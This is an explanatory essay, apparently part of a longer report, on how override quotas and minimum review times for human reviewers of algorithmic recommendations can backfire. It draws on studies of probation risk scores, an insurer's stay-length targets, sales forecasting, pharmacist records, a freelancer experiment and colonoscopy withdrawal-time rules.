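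Officers may also exceed 20 percent by chance, particularly if they have few cases. An officer with a long-run override rate of 15 percent has about a one in six chance of exceeding 20 percent over 20 cases, and about a one in fifty chance over 200. The draft doesn't specify whether the 20 percent applies to individual officers or to whole agencies. Applying it to agencies would produce fewer false alarms and give each officer less reason to manage their own override rate.

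Neither state's limit would catch a reviewer who never overrides. A minimum rate would, but it would also give that reviewer a reason to override for the sake of appearances.

### The evidence that overrides can make predictions worse

A good argument for limiting overrides, even if some officers evade the limit, is that many overrides are mistakes. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, tested this with the records of 259,571 people on probation or supervised release in the US federal system. Officers had scored each person on 15 predictors of reoffending, using a points-based tool rather than AI, and the total determined which of four risk levels the person was assigned. Officers could then override the level with a supervisor's approval. Cohen and colleagues checked whether police arrested the person again within 24 months.

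Officers overrode 10.6 percent of the risk levels. Just over half of these were policy overrides, made for categories of people named in judicial policy, chiefly those convicted of sex offences. The rest were discretionary. Cohen and colleagues compared the original and adjusted levels using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person without one. Ties count as half, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

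| Type of override | People | AUC of original level | AUC of adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other reasons | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The overrides made prediction worse in every group. Nearly all of them moved people to a higher risk level, and officers put most people with sex offence overrides in the top level, where they could no longer be told apart by risk. Discretionary overrides, the kind that a cap is meant to limit, worsened prediction much less.

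One objection is that people in higher levels get closer supervision, which may itself prevent new arrests. An officer who correctly spots a dangerous person would then look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0 percent both before and after the adjustment. This doesn't answer the objection, because both rates cover the same people, sorted in two ways, so the two rates would match however well supervision worked.

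An earlier study, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016), provides a better answer. It followed 58,524 people for a year. Officers more closely supervised the people they had moved to a higher risk level. For each person moved from the low level to the high one, officers had 3.1 contacts a month with that person or with others who knew them, such as employers, compared with 1.1 for each person who stayed at the low level.

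People moved from the low level to the high level had a rearrest rate of 4.2 percent, almost the same as the 4.0 percent for people who stayed low and far below the 32 percent for people the tool had rated high. People moved to the high level from the two middle levels were also rearrested at almost exactly the same rates as those who stayed at those levels, about 11 and 21 percent. Supervision could explain this only if it had lowered each group's rate to the one its original score predicted. Supervision may have had a modest effect that these figures don't show, but it is far more likely that the original scores were about right.

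The officers' stated reasons in the 2020 study suggest what went wrong. More than half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were factors the tool already scored, such as drug problems or criminal history, so officers were counting them twice. Other reasons, such as electronic monitoring, had more to do with the officer's workload than the person's risk.

These results also provide an independent check on the 5 to 15 percent band, though in probation rather than prison. Federal officers' discretionary overrides made up 5.1 percent of cases, just inside the band, yet they still made prediction worse. The other half of the prison standard would have revealed a problem, because only about 2 percent of discretionary overrides were downward, so in this system the direction of overrides was more informative than their number.

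A cap can help if reviewers respond by giving up their weakest overrides. The imaginary reviewer who overrode 4.7 percent of 1,000 recommendations caught 25 errors and spoiled 22 good decisions. If a 3 percent cap makes that reviewer demand stronger grounds, the reviewer catches 19 errors and spoils only 10 good decisions. The cap is then worthwhile unless a missed error does at least roughly twice as much harm as a spoiled decision. But a reviewer could also override as usual until the allowance runs out and then stop, and the cap would then remove good and bad overrides alike.

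Cohen and colleagues did not study a cap on overrides. They want officers to override sparingly but advise against a ban, because officers might then manipulate the scores or supervise low-risk people more closely than necessary. They don't propose a limit, and the only figures they found came from developers of risk assessment tools, who recommend an override rate of no more than 10 percent and perhaps no more than 2 or 3 percent. The case for a low limit may not apply in other fields. Riley cites child welfare research in which caseworkers' overrides may have improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities.

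### A 1 percent target in health insurance

A limit can also apply to how far reviewers depart from a prediction, rather than how often. The best-documented example comes from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. NaviHealth manages rehabilitation care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how many days they will need in a nursing home. A case manager then follows the patient's progress and either asks for more days or recommends ending payment. A doctor employed as a medical reviewer makes the final decision.

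Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm had predicted. In 2023, the company tightened the target to less than 1 percent. It calculated the target over a group of patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days in total, together they could stay no more than 101.

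This leaves very little room for disagreement. One case manager had 27 patients on the list. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days and the allowance less than 5 days. A single patient who caught pneumonia and stayed an extra week would exceed it, unless others left early. The limit in Ross and Herman's example also applies only to longer stays, so a case manager who sends people home too soon doesn't break it.

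The 2023 figure included short stays, where patients chose to recover at home or soon returned to hospital. If the company compared these stays with the full predicted length, a patient who got worse and went back to hospital after 3 days of a predicted 17 would have improved the case manager's figure by 14 days. Ross and Herman don't explain how the company counted these stays.

Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom the company fired in 2023, said that her managers held her to a target of 3 percent and then 1 percent. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. When a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery couldn't manage the stairs at home by his predicted discharge date, a manager had her ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them while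 seated. Lynch and two others said that the company refused most requests for more days and that case managers didn't always dare to make them, which would leave little record of the cases where they wanted more time.

UnitedHealth said naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors base adverse decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. A naviHealth spokesperson added that the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures and that the company didn't apply it to individual patients' care. The spokesperson also said supervisors would look into the reasons when someone missed the target, whereas former staff describe it as a cap.

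The documents show that the targets existed, but the evidence that they affected care comes from former employees' accounts and individual cases. It doesn't include a comparison of similar patients before and after 2022. This also isn't clearly gaming, since case managers who ended stays on the predicted day would have been doing what the target required.

A Goodhart effect still occurs. When case managers are free to disagree with the algorithm, a close match between predicted and actual stays is evidence that the predictions are good. Once their jobs depend on the match, they have a reason to make actual stays fit the predictions, so the match becomes weak evidence about the algorithm.

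Appeals offer some evidence from outside the company. Patients whose payments stop can appeal to a contractor that works for Medicare. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her number of appeals was too high, so this figure was also becoming a target. Another case manager said a supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the company could restart its review. NaviHealth said that repeat denials can have good reasons, such as a ramp having been installed at the patient's home, and that it asks patients why they appeal in order to improve its service.

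The federal agency that runs Medicare told Ross and Herman that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but can't end care based on the prediction alone. From 2024, its rules explicitly required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

The dispute is also in federal court in Minnesota, in the class action Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group. In November 2023 Payerchin reported, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states. By late September 2026 it had survived a major challenge and the company had to turn over internal information, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

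## Overriding in order to look vigilant

A reviewer can also get into trouble for overriding too rarely. The ICO treats routine agreement as a warning sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, and who approves the agent's proposals to freeze borrowers' accounts. It treats these approvals as evidence that the design of the oversight has failed. Such a reviewer lacks the information and authority to prevent mistakes, but a manager looking at a chart of individual override rates may well blame the reviewer anyway. A reviewer who expects this can avoid it by overriding some proposals.

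### The cheapest ways to disagree

The easiest way for reviewers to raise their override rate is to make trivial edits. If the software counts any change as an override, someone reviewing benefit claims can reword a sentence in the decision letter, and the log will record a disagreement even though the claimant gets the same payment. This does the claimant little harm, but the override rate no longer shows how often reviewers question decisions.

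If the measure counts only overrides that change the outcome, the reviewer can pick cases where a mistake is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose hiring software recommends 20 of 200 applicants for interview. Interviewers will notice if the reviewer adds a poor candidate to the list, but they will never meet a good candidate the reviewer removes, so that mistake stays hidden. Similarly, when a reviewer rejects a loan application, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

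*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) models this asymmetry mathematically. An expert advises an organisation on whether to take a safe option or a risky one. If the organisation chooses the safe option, it learns nothing about whether the advice was right, and the expert's reputation doesn't change. If it takes the risk, everyone sees the result. In the model, experts with good reputations need stronger evidence before they recommend the risk, because the organisation is more likely to act on their advice and expose them to a visible failure. The model has no override target, but it suggests that a reviewer who was short of overrides would look for them among the cases where the software recommended taking a chance on someone.

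Overriding in the direction that carries less blame often also hides the reviewer's mistakes, but not always. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may appeal and win, which exposes the mistake, but the office may still mind that less than paying a fraudster. Riley met pretrial officers who overrode because they feared blame, even though they had no minimum number of overrides to meet.

### What happens when staff adjust sales forecasts

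The best measurements of needless changes come from studies of sales forecasting. Companies use software to predict demand for each product, and their staff can accept or change each forecast. The software in these studies used simple statistical methods rather than AI, but the staff's task closely resembles review, and later sales show whether a change made the forecast more accurate.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings that approved adjustments. The drug company held 17 such meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

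Their article gives 75 percent as the average share of forecasts adjusted, but this can't be the share of all the forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, an earlier working paper on the same companies by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), puts the overall share at 19 percent. The three manufacturers adjusted between 61 and 92 percent of their forecasts. The retailer, which produced more than four fifths of the total, adjusted only 8 percent in one group of products and 14 percent in another. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that its four forecasters probably lacked the time to adjust more, because they had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week.

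At the manufacturers, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points, with most of the benefit coming from large changes. Fildes and Goodwin think forecasters tend to make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Small changes made little difference and sometimes made the forecast worse. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the research, goes further and concludes that the smaller adjustments often damaged accuracy.

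The working paper also recorded how often staff moved a forecast in the right direction. It counted an adjustment as small if it was below the median size for its company and direction. The manufacturers' results were:

| Adjustment | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% right | 74% right |
| Downward | 63% right | 79% right |

A small upward change was therefore little better than a coin toss. Even so, banning small changes would not have helped. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smallest half of the adjustments from data they had set aside for testing, the manufacturers' average error rose from 42.5 to 45.1 percent for upward adjustments and from 29.8 to 36.0 percent for downward ones. Many small changes were in the right direction but too small. Avoiding upward changes that should have been downward would have helped more. Removing half of these reduced the average error for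 upward adjustments to 35.0 percent.

To explain the many small changes, Fildes and Goodwin write that it was as if forecasters sometimes wanted to leave their "calling card" and show they were still doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings adjust more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire, feel they have done enough to justify the meeting and accept the rest as they are. This sounds a lot like overriding to look vigilant, but the evidence is an impression and an anecdote. Tiredness alone could explain the pattern in the meetings, and so could an agenda that puts the most important products first. Fildes and Goodwin don't describe any company that required a minimum number of adjustments.

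They put more weight on overconfidence. Forecasters usually felt they had good reasons for a change, and often they did. But people can think of an explanation for every movement in a sales graph, even random ones, and the effort of adjusting forecasts may give them a false sense of control over demand.

The retailer's results show how easily an outsider can misjudge a change. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent, but the forecasters were often estimating the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the most likely sales. Fildes and Goodwin criticise them for never defining this clearly, but many of the adjustments that looked terrible had a sensible purpose.

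### Pharmacists who count their interventions

Hospital pharmacists check what doctors prescribe, and their departments often justify their funding with the number of "interventions" the pharmacists record. An intervention might be stopping a drug or changing a dose, but many hospitals also count activities such as advising a patient. The evidence described here does not involve AI.

The claim that counting interventions encourages trivial work comes from within the pharmacy profession. Parrish (2018), in *Lecture 3—Measuring Pharmacy’s Work in the 21st Century*, calls the clinical intervention an ill-defined idea that describes value from the pharmacist's point of view. Parrish recalls that when a doctor accepted a recommendation, pharmacists congratulated themselves and looked for more interventions to make, usually without taking the benefit to patients into account. Parrish has worked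 in hospitals in several countries, so the account is informed, but it includes no count of trivial interventions.

The definition of an intervention can be broad. *Capturing Value*, a 2025 survey of 24 health-system specialty pharmacies, found that both technicians and pharmacists performed non-clinical interventions at 96 percent of them.

Turton, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of recording pharmacists' interventions at a 950-bed Australian hospital, and their results show how much the count can change when staff know that someone will use it. For 18 months, pharmacists recorded interventions only on audit days, about once a month, without knowing in advance which day the chief pharmacist would choose. They recorded an average of 259 per audit day. The hospital then had them record interventions every day in the electronic patient record, and the average fell to 57 a day.

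The change from paper to software doesn't explain the fall. On three days during the second period, the department told pharmacists that it would audit that day's interventions. They entered 231, 279 and 228 interventions on those days, using the same electronic system.

Turton and colleagues, all of whom worked in the hospital's pharmacy department, conclude that daily records greatly understate what pharmacists do, because recording takes time and people tire of it. If they are right, the pharmacists did much the same work on ordinary days but didn't write most of it down. The pharmacists might also have looked for more to do on audit days, or written down things barely worth recording.

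Pharmacists recorded about three times as many changes to drug treatment on audit days as under daily recording (45 against 14), five times as many activities such as reviewing records and counselling patients, and about 25 answers to questions about drugs a day against fewer than one. Padding would produce these larger increases outside drug treatment, because it is easier to answer another question than to find another prescribing error. Under-recording would also produce them, because a busy pharmacist is likely to skip the minor entries first. The pharmacists didn't grade interventions by importance, so the study can't confirm or refute the allegation that trivial ones rose.

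Inspectors and auditors have a similar reason to report something minor, since a report with no findings looks the same whether the inspection was thorough or careless. The incentive alone doesn't prove that they pad their reports, and honest inspections also find minor faults. But padding would change how minor findings relate to serious ones. Badly run sites probably tend to have both kinds of fault, so in honest reports the two should rise together. Inspectors who pad would report extra minor faults on visits where they found nothing serious.

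### What workers do when an evaluator can see them agree

Economic theory suggests that people will override for the sake of appearances even without a minimum. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who forecasts with the help of an algorithm. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm, and weak ones are less so. Workers know which type they are, but the manager has to guess from their forecasts and the results.

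Suppose that half the workers are skilled, and that skilled workers are right 90 percent of the time, weak workers 60 percent and the algorithm 80 percent. Ideally, only skilled workers would override the algorithm. But then, before the result was known, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, and a single agreement would lower the manager's estimate of the chance that the worker was skilled from 50 to about 43 percent. Weak workers would therefore start overriding too, although they are right only about 27 percent of the time when they disagree with the algorithm. Weitzner proves that the ideal arrangement can never last, and that in the resulting equilibrium weak workers sometimes override even when they think the algorithm is more likely to be right. In the same model without an algorithm, workers can simply report what they think.

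A field experiment tested whether people behave in roughly this way. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". The freelancers chose a category first and then saw an AI system's recommendation, which they knew to be right 85 percent of the time. If it differed from their choice, they could switch to it. They earned $10, and a human resources specialist scored them to help decide who would get a second job at double the pay.

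For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only their final accuracy. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be in another session of the same task.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
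| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Disagreements in which they kept their own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The extra overrides were no better than random ones. In a simulation, Almog randomly reversed 14 percent of the switches made by workers whose switching was hidden. Their gain from the AI fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the watched workers' gain of 20.3. The watched workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

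The workers seem to have feared that switching would make them look unsure of themselves. When choosing a quality to highlight in their public feedback, 12 percent of the hidden group chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 26 percent of the other groups, whose feedback was also supposed to show whether they had used the AI more than average. The fear had some basis. When Almog later had some of the watched workers score other people's results, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although they were paid for picking accurate partners. Telling workers that the specialist already knew of their good record made no difference.

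Almog's model shows how such a penalty works. Let *p* be the worker's confidence in their own answer, *κ* the AI's accuracy and *λ* the penalty the worker expects for each switch, measured in units of accuracy. The worker switches when

p < κ − λ

If there is no penalty for agreeing with an AI that is right 85 percent of the time, workers should switch to its answer whenever they are less than 85 percent sure of their own. The scores workers gave each other imply a penalty *λ* of about 0.36. A worker who expected that penalty would switch only when less than 49 percent sure, and would reject a lot of good advice. A reward for agreeing makes *λ* negative, which leads workers to give up answers they should have kept. Pressure in either direction reduces accuracy for someone who already judges well when to switch.

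The experiment shows that visibility can cause needless overrides, but it set no minimum override rate, and sorting images has lower stakes than deciding someone's benefits. None of the research described here shows reviewers of automated decisions overriding to meet a minimum rate. Such gaming is still a prediction, though Almog's result makes it more plausible.

### Target, blame or overconfidence

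A needless override is one the reviewer had no good reason to make, which is not the same as one that turned out wrong. The reviewer may make it to meet a target, to avoid blame if the recommendation goes badly, or because they mistakenly believe the recommendation is wrong. The override looks the same in the log whatever the reason, but other evidence could help tell the reasons apart.

| Evidence | Target | Fear of blame | Overconfidence |
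|---|---|---|---|
| When overrides rise | Near a deadline, among reviewers below the minimum | After a mistake becomes public | At no particular time |
| What reviewers change | Whatever is quickest and still counts | Mostly in the less blamed direction | Whatever they believe is wrong |
| Reviewer's private view of the recommendation | Probably right | Probably right, but risky to accept | Probably wrong |
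| If managers stop tracking overrides | Needless overrides fall | Little change | Little change |
| If managers take responsibility for results | Little change | Needless overrides fall | Little change |

A reviewer's private view of a recommendation is the most useful evidence of whether an override is sincere, and the hardest to get. An organisation could ask reviewers, before they decide, to estimate the chance that each recommendation is wrong, pay them a little for accurate estimates and keep the answers from their managers. Written reasons for an override are a poor substitute, because a reviewer who overrides to look vigilant can invent one.

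The evidence for overconfidence, or at least for sincere preferences, is fairly good. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Translators who correct machine translations also make many unnecessary changes. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, told five translation students to use as much of the machine's Finnish text as possible and correct only real errors. Most of their edits were correct, but 34 percent were unnecessary. This was a very small pilot with older translation systems, and the students may have wanted to impress their teachers. Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021), in *Investigating post-editing*, found that experienced translators tended to overcorrect too, so inexperience isn't the whole explanation.

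The direction of reviewers' overrides can suggest fear of blame but can't prove it. Federal probation officers' discretionary overrides almost all raised the assessed risk level. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, but so would sincerely overestimating the danger.

Almog's experiment allows a rough comparison between the effect of visibility and other causes of lost accuracy. Workers were randomly assigned to have their switching visible or hidden, so the two groups should have been equally overconfident, and visibility explains the 2.7-point difference in their accuracy. But even the workers whose switching was hidden were 5.9 points less accurate than the AI alone. Pride may explain some of that gap, since people can dislike deferring to a machine even when nobody is watching, but much of it was probably honest misjudgement. If so, a manager who stopped tracking overrides in a similar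 job would recover only the smaller part of the lost accuracy.

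## Minimum review times

An organisation worried about rubber-stamping can set a minimum review time instead of regulating overrides. The hiring reviewer typically spends 40 seconds on an application, but the software might not let them accept or change a recommendation until two minutes have passed. The idea is that careful reviewers take longer than careless ones, so requiring more time should make all reviewers careful.

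A review can last the required time without the reviewer reading throughout, because the clock also runs while nobody is reading. Without a minimum, reviewers gain little by leaving files open, so a long review probably means a lot of reading. Once every review must last at least two minutes, someone who used to read for 40 seconds can comply by either reading or waiting for another 80 seconds. The log would show the same duration in both cases, although many reviews lasting just over two minutes might arouse suspicion.

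Waiting out a minimum review time can also take less of a reviewer's time than reading, because waits can overlap. Reviewing 200 applications a week takes 2 hours and 13 minutes at 40 seconds each, and 6 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each. If the manager doesn't allow for the extra four and a half hours and still wants the work done fast, the reviewer could open three applications in separate windows and let all three clocks run at once. This is a prediction, and none of the research described here documents it among reviewers of automated decisions.

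### How six minutes became a standard

The best test of the idea comes from colonoscopy, where inspection time was a sign of good work before it became a rule. A doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while pulling the tube out, mainly to find and remove adenomas, which are growths (polyps) that can turn into cancer. In the studies of time rules below, the doctors worked without AI recommendations and examined patients rather than checking someone else's decision. But like reviewers, they didn't notice what they missed. Rex (2023) points out in *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* that this lets a very poor performer believe they are extremely good.

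Rex, who helped write the American standards, traces the time rule to a 1997 study of repeated examinations, in which individual doctors missed between 17 and 48 percent of adenomas. The two who missed the fewest took about 8 minutes on average to withdraw the scope from a normal bowel. In 2002, an American task force used this finding to recommend that withdrawal take at least 6 to 10 minutes on average, on what Rex calls minimal evidence.

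Better evidence came from *Colonoscopic withdrawal times and adenoma detection during screening colonoscopy* (Barclay, Vicari and colleagues, 2006), which compared 12 experienced doctors at a private practice in Rockford, Illinois. They had screened 2,053 people, all of whom were being screened for the first time. In procedures where they removed no polyps, the doctors' average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged 6 minutes or more found neoplasia (mostly adenomas) in 28.3 percent of patients, compared with 11.8 percent for the faster doctors. The figures for advanced growths were 6.4 and 2.6 percent.

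It is important to look only at examinations without removals, because removing a polyp takes time and would make successful examinations look slow. Similarly, in review logs, if an override takes longer to record than an agreement, reviewers who override often will seem to read more slowly. A fair comparison would therefore use only the cases where they agreed.

Barclay and colleagues called their study preliminary and warned that the effect of varying withdrawal times was unknown. In the same year, two American specialist societies responded by setting the recommended minimum withdrawal time at 6 minutes.

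The correlation has held up well. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, a 2026 analysis of 31,780 colonoscopies, reports that doctors found adenomas in 7.7 percent of the quickest quarter of examinations and 36.5 percent of the slowest. But the correlation doesn't show whether withdrawing slowly helps doctors find adenomas or whether thorough doctors are also slower. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, raised this question when reporting on a hospital that had made its doctors slow down.

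### Two rules with opposite results

*Effect of institution-wide policy of colonoscopy withdrawal time* (Sawhney, Cury and colleagues, 2008) followed 23,910 colonoscopies at a hospital that asked all 42 of its endoscopists (the doctors who perform colonoscopies) to spend at least 7 minutes withdrawing the scope. Nurses recorded the times, and the doctors received their compliance rates. Compliance in examinations without treatment rose from 65 percent to almost 100 percent. The number of polyps found per colonoscopy, 0.48 at the start, did not rise significantly, either overall or for small, medium or large polyps separately.

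The correlation had suggested that polyp detection would rise a lot. Suppose that 35 percent of all withdrawals were too short at first and that these found half as many polyps as the longer ones, a smaller gap than in Rockford. If time alone explained the gap, full compliance would have raised the average from 0.48 polyps per examination to about 0.58. An increase of that size would have been easy to detect in nearly 24,000 examinations.

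The Rockford practice also introduced a minimum, set at 8 minutes, and detection there rose. *Effect of a time-dependent colonoscopic withdrawal protocol on adenoma detection* (2008) reports that the practice's doctors, who also used careful inspection techniques, screened 2,325 people over 13 months and found neoplasia in 34.7 percent of them, up from 23.5 percent before. They also found advanced growths more often, and a quarter of these were less than a centimetre across, compared with a tenth before. This suggests that the doctors were looking more closely.

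The other differences between the two rules probably matter more than the extra minute. The 7-minute policy set a total, which a doctor could reach by slowing down anywhere. The Rockford doctors had instructions on how to inspect the bowel, and NEJM Clinician reports that they aimed to spend 2 minutes on each segment. A doctor who hurried through the first three segments couldn't make up for it by lingering in the last. The Rockford doctors had also set the target themselves, after seeing how widely their own results varied.

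Rockford changed the time and the technique together, so its results can't separate their effects. Doctors who still averaged less than 8 minutes found neoplasia in 23.3 percent of patients, almost exactly the practice's old rate, while those who took longer found it in 37.8 percent. The faster doctors may have needed more time, or they may have ignored the inspection protocol as well as the minimum time. Neither hospital had a control group.

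### When slowing down helps

A minimum can only help people who would otherwise fall below it. One endoscopy department adopted a 6-minute minimum in January 2008. Its doctors found polyps in 46.6 percent of screening examinations before the policy and 48.2 percent after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They found polyps in 48.3 percent of examinations that took more than 6 minutes and only 20.9 percent of shorter ones. The department took this gap as support for a mandatory minimum, but the figures imply that only a few percent of its examinations were short, so the policy had very few to lengthen.

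Other places that were already slow also saw little change. *Effect of simply recording colonoscopy withdrawal time* (2010) compared the five months before and after a hospital started recording withdrawal times. The share of examinations that found polyps rose from 37.7 to 41.2 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. After recording began, withdrawals that found nothing averaged 11 minutes. A sample of the polyps suggests that the extra ones may mostly have been small growths other than adenomas. If so, they would resemble the trivial edits of a reviewer who wants to seem vigilant, but this difference could also be due to chance.

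*The Effect of Midyear Report Cards on Colonoscopy Quality Measures* (Suradkar, Lebwohl and colleagues, 2019) found that annual report cards made no significant difference to the time or adenoma detection of 15 doctors in New York, who were already averaging more than 10 minutes.

The doctors at Basel's university hospital, by contrast, had been rushing. *Monitoring colonoscopy withdrawal time significantly improves the adenoma detection rate* (Vavricka, Sulz and colleagues, 2016) describes how nurses secretly timed seven experienced gastroenterologists with a stopwatch. The doctors' median withdrawal time was 4.5 minutes when they had nothing to remove, and 85 percent of those withdrawals took less than the recommended 6 minutes. After the researchers told the doctors about the timing, the median rose to 7.3 minutes and 13 percent were too short. The share of patients in whom they found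 an adenoma rose from 21.4 to 36.0 percent.

The second group of patients included fewer men, who tend to have more adenomas, so the mix of sexes doesn't explain the increase. But the doctors knew they were being watched, and they may have changed more than their speed. Rex cites research in which doctors recorded on video generally knew how to examine a bowel well but did not always do so unless they knew about the camera. For an employer, this suggests that monitoring helps, whether or not the time itself caused the improvement.

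Randomised trials provide the best evidence that time matters. *Impact of 9-Minute Withdrawal Time on the Adenoma Detection Rate* (2020) assigned 1,027 patients at several hospitals to withdrawals of 6 or 9 minutes, with a timer to help the doctor adjust the speed. Doctors found adenomas in 27.1 percent of the 6-minute group and 36.6 percent of the 9-minute group. The difference was larger among less experienced doctors, whose rates were 23.5 and 36.8 percent. The Hospitalist reports that a trial in China also found that doctors missed fewer adenomas with 9 minutes than with 6.

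| What changed | Comparison | Found before, or with less time | Found after, or with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of at least 6 minutes | Before and after | Polyps in 46.6% of examinations | 48.2%, not significant |
| Policy of at least 7 minutes | Trend over time | 0.48 polyps per examination | No significant increase |
| At least 8 minutes and careful inspection | Before and after | Neoplasia in 23.5% of patients | 34.7% |
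| Recording the time | Before and after | Polyps in 37.7% of examinations | 41.2%, not significant |
| Telling doctors about the timing | Before and after | Adenomas in 21.4% of patients | 36.0% |
| 9 minutes instead of 6, with a timer | Random assignment | Adenomas in 27.1% of patients | 36.6% |

The first trial also helps explain why the 7-minute policy failed. The three extra minutes raised the number of polyps per examination from 0.9 to 1.1, or about 22 percent. If the 7-minute policy added two minutes to a third of withdrawals, the same gain per minute would have raised the hospital's average by only about 5 percent, from 0.48 to just over 0.50. Ordinary variation could easily hide an increase that small. The policy's failure is therefore only weak evidence that extra time is useless, though it is strong evidence that time alone doesn't account for the gap between fast and slow doctors.

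According to Schoenfeld (2024), in *Quality Indicators for Colonoscopy*, the two American specialist societies have since raised the recommended average from 6 to 8 minutes, partly because of randomised trials. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) also teaches the 8-minute figure in a 2026 course. The standard applies to a doctor's average over normal examinations without a biopsy, not to each patient, so doctors can spend less time on easy examinations and more on hard ones. A minimum for each patient would make them wait even when they had seen everything. The societies don't count time among their priority indicators, which include the share of patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma.

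The benefit of a longer review also depends on the case. Widjaja, Bhandari and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawal time in excellent or very poor bowel preparation qualities*, examined 8,331 screening colonoscopies at a New York hospital. Longer withdrawals were associated with finding more polyps when the bowel was moderately clean, but there was no clear association when it was very clean or very dirty. They suggest that doctors can see everything quickly in a very clean bowel, and that no amount of time reveals polyps hidden by solid stool. Only 108 patients were in the cleanest group, so the study could have missed a real effect there. The explanation would apply to paperwork too, because a reviewer gains little from two more minutes with a simple application, or with a file that lacks the document needed to judge it.

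### Making people wait for an AI's advice

Software can enforce a wait more strictly than a hospital policy can, by hiding the AI's recommendation or disabling the accept button. Researchers usually study such delays as one kind of *cognitive forcing function*, which *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes as an intervention that interrupts habitual reasoning so that people think analytically. Many of these interventions require people to do a task, such as naming an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. In earlier research that the paper discusses, making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced their overreliance on it, but they often found the most effective interventions frustrating.

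A minimum review time only requires reviewers to wait, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) ran experiments in which people answered 30 questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, made a final choice and then learned whether it was right. When people trusted the AI highly, a 10-second pause after the advice made them less likely to accept wrong advice. Making them wait before the advice, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help. One plausible reason is that people who have just seen the advice can compare it with their own answer, while people still waiting for it have nothing new to consider.

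Those pauses came only when trust was high, which is when people needed them most. In the same paper's diagnosis task, doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. A fixed minimum would also slow down people who are too suspicious, and pauses didn't make them any more willing to accept good advice. An employer couldn't easily limit pauses to moments of high trust. The participants reported their trust after each question, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't infer it accurately enough from behaviour alone.

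If people are free to move on during a delay, they may decide without the advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies, using written cases and a countdown clock. Participants answered and moved to the next case before the recommendation appeared in 103 of the 306 decisions where it would have been correct, and in 31 of the 102 where it would have been incorrect. The delay thus kept good and bad advice from them at similar rates, about a third of the time. Some participants who saw a recommendation that conflicted with their first choice said that it made them reconsider.

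People who choose to take longer don't necessarily judge more independently. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated for longer but tended to follow the AI more often when it was wrong. This was a trend in a small experiment, not a firm result. It fits a familiar kind of slow review, in which someone worries over a case, can't resolve it and defers to the AI.

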